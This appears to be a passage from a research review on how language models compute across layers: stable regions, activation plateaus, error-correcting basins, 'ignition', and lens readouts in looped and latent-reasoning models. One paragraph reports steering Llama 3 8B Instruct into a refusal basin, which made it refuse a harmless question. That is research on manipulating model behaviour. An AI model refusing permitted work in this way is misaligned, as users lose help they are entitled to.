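An earlier study found similar switches in smaller models. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, blended the states that two prompts produce after the first layer, at the last token. They let the remaining layers run on the blend and measured how far the final state had moved from that of the first prompt:

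relative distance = |F(A + α(B − A)) − F(A)| / |F(B) − F(A)|

where A and B are the two first-layer states and F stands for all the later layers.

For example, Janiak and colleagues blended the states for "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". As the blend shifted from one to the other in Qwen2-0.5B, the output barely moved at first, then jumped, then barely moved again. The model's predictions showed a similar jump, measured by the difference between the logits of the two prompts' top predictions. For similar prompts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output moved at an almost steady rate. They conclude that the residual stream contains *stable regions*, within which changes have little effect on the output, and that similar prompts usually share a region.

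They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from books, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines, and the curves grew sharper during training, with OLMo-1B levelling off before OLMo-7B. These curves are medians over many pairs, so they could also have sharpened because the jumps for different pairs moved closer together. The researchers therefore measured the steepest slope of each individual curve, which also increased with model size and training.

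The study reports similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not for Gemma. In larger Qwen2 models, the results for similar and dissimilar prompts differed less. The researchers suggest that more capable models may distinguish even very similar prompts more precisely. If so, a region is not a fixed category of meaning, because a more capable model may divide it further.

Janiak and colleagues measured only the final state, so their main results don't show where in the network the switch forms. When they blended the states after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump. This suggests that the layers before the seventh contribute to the sharpness but don't account for all of it.

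### A sharp boundary can form gradually

In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the layers responsible. They blended two states early in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, and recorded the result at every later layer. Each successive layer made the flat parts flatter and the boundary between them steeper. They then varied where they blended the states and where they recorded the result. The boundary grew sharper with more layers in between, wherever those layers were, although early layers sharpened it somewhat more than late ones.

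The MLPs cause most of the sharpening. When Shinkle and Heimersheim fixed the output of every MLP at its average over all the blends, the flat parts disappeared. Doing the same to the attention outputs changed the curves only slightly. A version of GPT-2 Large without normalization gave almost the same curves as the original, so the sharpening doesn't require normalization.

A simple calculation shows how gentle steps can produce a sharp switch. Suppose every layer moves the share s slightly towards the nearer end:

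new share = 3s² − 2s³

No layer changes the share by more than 0.1. After several layers, the shares for four blends are:

| Layers completed | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent A | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| 45 percent A | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 55 percent A | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| 60 percent A | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.998 |

Each column shows how one layer responds to different inputs, and by the sixth layer the response is nearly all-or-none. Each row shows how the state for one input changes through the network, and no row contains a jump. All six layers apply the same rule, and each moves the state a little further in the same direction, so this model computes gradually even though its final response is nearly all-or-none.

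The reverse is also possible. If a single layer set the margin between two tokens to 6α, the margin would appear all at once at that layer but increase linearly with α.

### Basins that pull states together

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, asked whether the states that real text produces occupy special places in the residual stream. They rotated a state x in small steps without changing its length, passed each rotated version through a few layers, and measured how quickly the output moved:

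speed = |d f(x(θ)) / dθ|

where x(θ) is the state after a rotation by the angle θ and f stands for the layers. Low speed means that these layers bring nearby states closer together. A region of low speed is a *basin*, and a peak of high speed between two basins is a barrier.

The researchers rotated one state from natural text into another, and compared this with rotations between two kinds of artificial states. They made *shuffled* states by swapping individual entries between natural states, which keeps each entry's average and spread. *Gaussian* states also kept the correlations between entries. Pairs of natural states usually had a barrier between them, while pairs of artificial states generally shared one basin. The table shows how often a randomly chosen natural pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial pair (0.5 is chance).

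| Artificial states | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 0.980 | 0.996 | 0.986 |
| Gaussian | 0.963 | 0.984 | 0.938 |

These controls are strong because a network that created barriers between any two distant states would also separate the artificial ones. So the barriers must depend on something about natural states beyond their averages and correlations. But each comparison used only 128 pairs, and the researchers expect more complicated results for very similar states, such as the same word in slightly different contexts.

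The barriers also seem to build up over several layers. In Llama they were clear over layers 16 to 19 together, but over a single layer the speed profiles for natural and artificial states did not differ significantly. Measurements of state length support this. Layers usually lengthen natural states moderately, but at many depths they shorten artificial ones. As artificial states passed through more layers, their growth gradually approached that of natural states. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction spread over many layers.

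To test whether basins affect the output, they pushed states from English text towards Chinese at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. One method used the fixed push that worked best on a tuning set, and the other adjusted the push for each state so that it landed at the bottom of the next basin. On 10,000 tokens of web text outside the tuning set, the model's top prediction was Chinese for 74.8 percent of tokens with the fixed push and 77.9 percent with the adjusted one. The share of predictions that were clearly not Chinese fell from 8.2 to 6.6 percent. The gain is modest, but even the best possible push for each token would have reached only 82.4 percent Chinese.

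In a separate demonstration on Llama 3 8B Instruct, the researchers pushed only the state at the first token of a response to "Why is the sky blue?" into a basin associated with refusals. The model refused to answer, and the states at later tokens also fell into that basin. A single push can therefore switch the model's behaviour, but the later states depend partly on the words the model has already written, which helps keep them there.

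A model that predicts well must treat many slightly different contexts alike, so its output should change little around natural states. This could explain its robustness to small changes. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) looked for a more specific effect in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. In six models, they rotated early states towards directions for concepts such as wealth or gender, and towards mixtures of two such directions, until the output had changed by a set amount.

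If a model responded only to the overall size of a change, an even mixture of two equally effective directions would need the same rotation as either direction alone. The researchers describe any departure from this with an exponent p. For such a pair,

sin(angle for the mixture) / sin(angle for one direction) = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

With p = 2 the ratio is 1. The measured p was about 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random ones. For wealth and gender it was 2.4, so an even mixture would have to go about 6 percent further. The models do seem to favour meaningful directions, but this effect is much weaker than the switch between two countries. One of the six models was Gemma 2 9B, so at least one Gemma model shows flat regions under this method.

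### Does the model show ignition?

Gurnee and colleagues designed the mixture experiment to test a prediction from neuroscience. Global workspace theory holds that people become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that many specialized brain processes can read from. The theory predicts that this entry, which neuroscientists call *ignition*, is all-or-none.

Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues describe all-or-none states in the brain in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Anthropic invited Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, to comment. When a stimulus is strong enough to reach awareness, brain activity suddenly amplifies itself after about 250 milliseconds and settles into a sustained state across many regions. A weaker stimulus causes only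 a local wave that soon dies away. Exactly at the threshold, the same stimulus can produce either outcome, so the distribution of responses over many trials has two peaks.

Ignition in the brain thus has a threshold in stimulus strength, and it begins suddenly. Within a single transformer prediction, the closest counterpart to time is depth.

In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache wrote that "Ignition remains to be fully demonstrated". They proposed showing a model an image at increasing contrast. If ignition occurs, the J-space representation should switch on at a threshold, while earlier layers respond in proportion to the contrast. They also suggested looking for two-peaked responses at the threshold and for competition between two contents.

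Gurnee and colleagues then added the mixture experiment. In a later note, Dehaene and Naccache acknowledged that ambiguity in the initial layers quickly gives way to an all-or-none representation in the J-space. However, they kept the original heading and concluded from the new results only that the system has a limited capacity.

That caution seems right, because the mixture experiment differs from their proposal. Increasing α strengthens one country and weakens the other, so it tests which of two contents dominates, whereas increasing an image's contrast would test whether a single content enters at all. The two peaks also arise differently. In the brain, they can come from repetitions of the same stimulus, but the model produces essentially the same state each time it gets the same input, so its peaks come from different sentences.

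The evidence for competition is mixed. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to copy a sentence while thinking about one topic and silently solving an arithmetic problem. The answer to the problem reached the top five J-lens tokens in 72 percent of trials, compared with 95 percent when the problem was the only extra task. When the model had to think about two topics and do no arithmetic, the topics hardly interfered with each other. Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether the competition they observed resembles the sharp ignition seen in brains.

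A transformer also lacks the feedback loops that sustain ignition in the brain. Successive layers could still amplify a small difference, as in the calculation above, but only in a fixed number of steps.

### When "ignition" refers to depth

Some studies of language models use the word "ignition" for a sudden change across layers. *The Ignition Index* takes the S-shaped curve that describes the brain's response to stimulus strength and replaces stimulus strength with layer number. The paper calls the two measurements structurally analogous, but the fitted curve describes how quickly information becomes readable with depth, not whether the response has a threshold.

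In the study, the researcher varied input strength by masking or corrupting tokens and predicted that stronger inputs would produce steeper curves over the layers. The results did not confirm this. The steepness values are also hard to interpret. They average 113, which by the paper's formula means a transition lasting 0.04 layers, far too short to resolve with one measurement per layer. Even with shuffled labels, which leave nothing real to detect, the average is 11.8, implying a transition of 0.37 layers.

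*The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (Lam-Muir, 2026) provides better evidence for a jump with depth. The study used a small model with 30 million parameters that runs the same four layers repeatedly and answers questions about invented facts. In the iteration where the correct answer first took the lead, its margin over the strongest rival typically rose by 6 to 10 logits. The margin becomes positive in that iteration by definition, so only the size of the rise is informative. In 96 percent of cases, the rise was above the 90th percentile for comparable steps, in which the margin was similar but the answer did not take the lead.

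This jump cannot come from the softmax, because the study measured logits. But one iteration contains four layers, so the change might be spread across them, and Lam-Muir locates the jump in the readout rather than the underlying computation. The study also didn't blend any inputs, so it doesn't show whether the model has a threshold between two alternatives.

### Which claims about discreteness remain

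The experiments with blended inputs are good evidence that, when two inputs differ enough, the later layers rarely keep a proportional mixture and usually treat the blend as one or the other. This limits what gradual computation could look like, because the later layers do not hold a 60 percent "France" state and slowly adjust the percentage. The model can still be uncertain about its next word, since a state that clearly represents France can lead to similar probabilities for several continuations.

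The stronger claim that one particular layer makes the choice does not follow. In GPT-2 Large, the boundary sharpened gradually from layer to layer, and in Claude Sonnet 4.5 the switch narrowed over about a fifth of the network. In an individual trial, though, a state halfway between two countries could either drift towards one of them over many layers or stay in the middle and then jump within a single layer. Gurnee and colleagues show distributions for the most ambiguous mixtures at only four layers, which are too few to distinguish these cases. Plotting each trial's share at every layer would distinguish them.

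Even that plot would show how the model resolves an ambiguous word, not how it answers a question. An ordinary prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the" contains no blend, so its share is 0 or 1 at every layer by definition, whether the model works out "trumpet" in one layer or in twenty.

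## What do lenses show when the number of steps is known?

With an ordinary model and ordinary text, nobody knows in advance how many steps an answer takes, so researchers have nothing to check a lens curve against. This problem doesn't arise with models that run the same layers a fixed number of times, or with tasks where researchers can calculate every intermediate result themselves.

### Models that repeat their layers

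A *looped transformer* applies one block of layers repeatedly and feeds the block's output back in as its input:

h_t = F(h_{t−1}), for t = 1, …, T

where F is the whole block and T is the number of loops. Ouro, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, is of this kind. Its 2.6-billion-parameter version runs 48 layers four times. Training scores the prediction after every loop, and a small added component, the exit gate, learns when to stop looping. Huginn, another looped model, repeats a block of only four layers between two opening and two closing layers. Each loop also receives the output of the opening layers again, and training scores only the prediction after the closing layers.

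A looped block could follow one link of a chain on each pass, applying the same rule but producing a new result instead of refining the previous one. Repetition therefore does not guarantee the refinement that the iterative inference hypothesis describes.

Wang and Reid (2026) tested both models in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. In Ouro, the logit lens's predictions came close to the final output at the ends of the loops. The KL divergence between the two was 1.7 nats after the first loop, 0.5 after the second and 0.1 after the third (a nat is about 1.44 bits). After the third loop, the top token matched the final one 92 percent of the time.

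This smooth average combines answers that appear in different loops. When the prompt asked for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" ranked first after one loop. For a riddle about the currency of a boot-shaped country, the J-lens showed "boots" and "shoe" during the first loop and "Italy" from the second. The sum 47 + 38 did not settle in the middle layers until the fourth loop.

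Wang and Reid conclude that convergence is mostly complete by the third loop, because results from the J-lens, the logit lens and the exit gate all agree. The gate is weaker evidence than this suggests. It assigns stopping probabilities of 0.03, 0.14, 0.34 and 0.49 to the four loops, so the model would still run the last loop about half the time. The gate is also not independent of the readouts, since Zhu and colleagues trained it on the prediction losses at the end of each loop.

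Interventions show that the later loops keep working on the answer. When Wang and Reid replaced an intermediate concept with another in loops 2 to 4, the answer changed to match in 38 percent of trials, compared with only 21 percent when they replaced it in loop 2 alone. When the loop-2 replacement failed, the answer matching the new concept typically ranked 7th at the end of loop 2 and 44th by the end of loop 4, while the original answer returned to first place. The later loops had evidently worked out the original answer again from the prompt. This repeated work on one answer is close to refinement, although each loop contains 48 layers that may do quite different things.

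### The same run can look smooth or jagged

Ouro's curve is smooth only when measured at the ends of loops. There, the logit lens's top token matched the token the model produced next 64 to 71 percent of the time, compared with only 1 to 7 percent in the middle of a loop. The output is readable at the loop ends because training included a loss on the predictions from those states.

Huginn's readouts are even less smooth. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the model for 16 loops on short arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2. Under the logit lens, the final answer's average rank jumped at the fourth layer of each loop, where the readout contained words such as "friendships". When they passed the same states through the model's two closing layers before decoding, the fourth layer gave digits, while the first gave words such as "clarification".

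Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) offer a likely reason in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. In Huginn and two of the other three looped models they studied, each layer's state soon stops changing from one loop to the next, but different layers settle in different states. Readouts taken at every layer would therefore keep fluctuating even after the model had converged, while readouts taken once per loop would level off.

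Training also shapes the curve. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) trained small looped models on invented biographies. After each loop, they used a trained lens to measure how many bits of information about a fact, such as a person's birthplace, could be recovered. When training scored only the last loop, the facts became readable gradually, and more slowly the more people the model had to memorize. In an eight-loop model, the curve reached 95 percent of its final value about halfway through the loops with 20,000 people, but 84 percent of the way through with 100,000.

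The researchers then trained matching models with a score and a separate normalization at every loop. In all eight configurations, the lens recovered about 8.9 bits after the first loop, almost exactly the final value, compared with at most 5.3 bits without this supervision. The final results were practically the same with and without it, so the task did not require readability to rise gradually.

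### When the readable region follows the lens

The J-lens's target, the layer on which it measures a state's average effect, is usually the last one, but Wang and Reid gave Huginn several lenses with targets at different loops. On a prompt about the capital of "the country famous for sushi", they found "Tokyo" in first place at these loops:

| Target of the lens | Loops where "Tokyo" ranks first |
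|---|---|
| End of loop 4 | 2–3 |
| End of loop 8 | 7 |
| End of loop 12 | 10–11 |
| End of the model, after loop 16 | 14–15 |

All four lenses decoded the same run. A researcher using only the usual lens would conclude that the model found the answer near the end, even though the answer was readable from the second loop.

Uneven targets can also create the false appearance of a gradual rise. With the original four lenses, the number of words related to a question about elephants seemed to grow with depth. When every loop had its own target, the number stayed roughly level through the middle of the network and jumped only at the last layers.

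Layers can be working even when the readout is level. Huginn was recomputing "Tokyo" from the prompt in every loop. When Wang and Reid withheld the opening layers' output from loop 8 onward, the answer's median rank worsened from 11 to 2,749 within one loop and to about 40,000 after that.

The same problem can affect a J-lens on an ordinary model. Higher layers are closer to the target, so words may become readable simply because the distance shrinks. The reach of the lens varies, though. In Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary 64-layer model, "Italy" was still readable 39 layers before the target, even though the J-lens's top token at that distance matched the final output only 2 percent of the time. Researchers could check a word's sudden appearance by building several lenses with different targets. If the layer where the word first appears moves with the target, that layer reflects the reach of the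 lens.

### Following a chain one link at a time

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock et al., 2026) uses a task with known steps. The prompt lists the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, and the model has to name the node a given number of links from a starting node. At each layer, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the model's state just before the answer to identify the nodes along the way. The table shows the first layer where each node became readable on four-link questions, in one run per model. All three models answered every question correctly in these runs.

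| Model | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, 4 layers run 8 times | 8 | 11 | 15 | 16 |
| Ordinary, 32 layers | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Ordinary, with extra training scores at layers 8, 16 and 24 | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 |

In the looped model, the nodes appear one after another, while in the ordinary model none appear for 25 layers and then the whole chain appears within five. Massoli and colleagues found a similar contrast for stored facts. The looped models reached half of their final readability after 23 to 65 percent of their depth, while ordinary models of the same width, with as many layers as the looped models ran in total, took 81 to 88 percent.

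The ordinary model's early layers may have contributed to the answer even though the burst came late. Sesodia and colleagues read only the position before the answer, and the model could have computed intermediate results at other positions, such as where two links lead from each node. They did not test this by patching the ordinary model.

The choice of readout matters even in the looped model. On eight-link questions, the classifiers found the staircase in three runs, but the logit lens followed the nodes in only one. In the other two, it showed only the answer, and not reliably until after the last loop. Eight separate steps can therefore look like a single late jump through the logit lens.

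Patching gives mixed support for the idea that the model carries the current node forward. The researchers copied the state after the second loop from a prompt with the same cycle but a different starting node. In three of five runs, at least 97 percent of the answers then followed the other starting node. If the copied state simply held the current node, then copying it into a prompt with a different cycle should make the model continue from that node along the new links. This happened in at most 19 percent of cases, and more often than chance in only one run.

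Massoli and colleagues obtained clearer results with a looped model that answers ten-step questions about stored facts in six loops. In loops 2 to 5, replacing only the part of the state that identifies the current entity changed the final answer to the expected one in 79 to 97 percent of cases. But after replacements in the first four loops, the new answer ranked first in at most 0.4 percent of cases before the fifth loop and in at least 77 percent after it. A lens that tracked only the answer would have shown one jump, although the model had been working through the steps all along.

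### Polynomial steps in hidden vectors

Researchers may know the steps of a task without knowing which ones the model carries out. Liang and Pan (2026) studied this in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* using a training method called CODI. CODI trains a model to produce a few hidden vectors before its answer instead of writing out its reasoning. The same network also learns to write out the steps, and training pulls its state just before the answer towards the state it has at the same point when it writes them out.

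The task starts with one number and updates it with each further input:

s_t = s_{t−1} · x_t + 1 (mod 50)

For the inputs 3, 7 and 4, the successive values are 3, 22 and 39. The last value is 39 because 22 × 4 + 1 = 89 and 89 − 50 = 39. In a three-layer model with six hidden vectors, the logit lens gave the middle value (22 here) an average probability of 0.36 to 0.71 at the six positions. Patching confirmed that the model uses this value. After the researchers changed the second input, restoring the original state at the start of the hidden reasoning brought accuracy back to 100 percent.

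Restoring the last input at the hidden vectors had no effect, but restoring it at the answer position after the second layer corrected every answer. The model thus computed the middle value in the hidden vectors and combined it with the last input only when answering.

With three updates, both intermediate values were readable, but with four to 31 updates, only the last one or two were. Giving the model up to 20 hidden vectors did not change this pattern on the longest chains.

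Liang and Pan attribute this to information lost in the updates. For example, multiplying by 10 modulo 50 has only five possible results, so the next value depends only on the previous value's remainder after division by 5. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 lose information in this way, and there is only about a 1 percent chance that five updates in a row all preserve it. A model can therefore often predict the answer from the last few inputs and a rough summary of the earlier ones.

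When the modulus was prime, no update lost information, and accuracy dropped sharply. In the modulus-41 example, the late intermediate value was also no longer readable. This supports the explanation, so the lens did not necessarily fail when it missed the early values. The missing values also do not prove that the model ignores the early inputs, because restoring those inputs at some hidden vectors recovered part of the accuracy. The published probabilities are averages over layers and prompts, so we cannot tell from them whether a readable value appeared suddenly.

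### Family stories in pretrained models

These looped and polynomial experiments mostly use small models trained on one artificial task, often with examples of every chain length. Ordinary pretrained models have had no such training, so it is unclear whether they form similar chains.

*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary conditions. It tests GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models with up to 14 billion parameters on short family stories. A story might state that Michael has a son named John and that John has a sister named Elizabeth, then end with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". Each story contains 2 to 10 relations to combine, and the answer is always one token.

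Under the logit lens, family words had most of the probability from about two-thirds of the way through the network onward. In most smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for every story length. In several larger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for easier stories. Csordás and colleagues had found no such shift on harder problems, but they averaged over all the tokens of longer answers. Even so, a delay of several layers does not show that each relation has its own step.

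Curth and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. They either updated all the weights or used LoRA, which trains small additions to the existing weights. They applied LoRA only to the attention parts. Both methods taught the models to solve new stories of the trained lengths, but the lens results differed. After full fine-tuning, family words became readable at much earlier layers, and accuracy rose at later layers for longer stories. After LoRA, the answers became readable at about the same depth as before, whatever the story's length.

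Using activation patching, the researchers found that the LoRA models also spent more layers combining information on longer stories, a pattern that had not appeared with the logit lens. One likely reason is that LoRA barely changed the depth at which family words become readable, so they became readable at the same depth for short and long chains. The fully fine-tuned models lost their general language ability, so their clearer layer-by-layer pattern is weak evidence about ordinary pretrained models.
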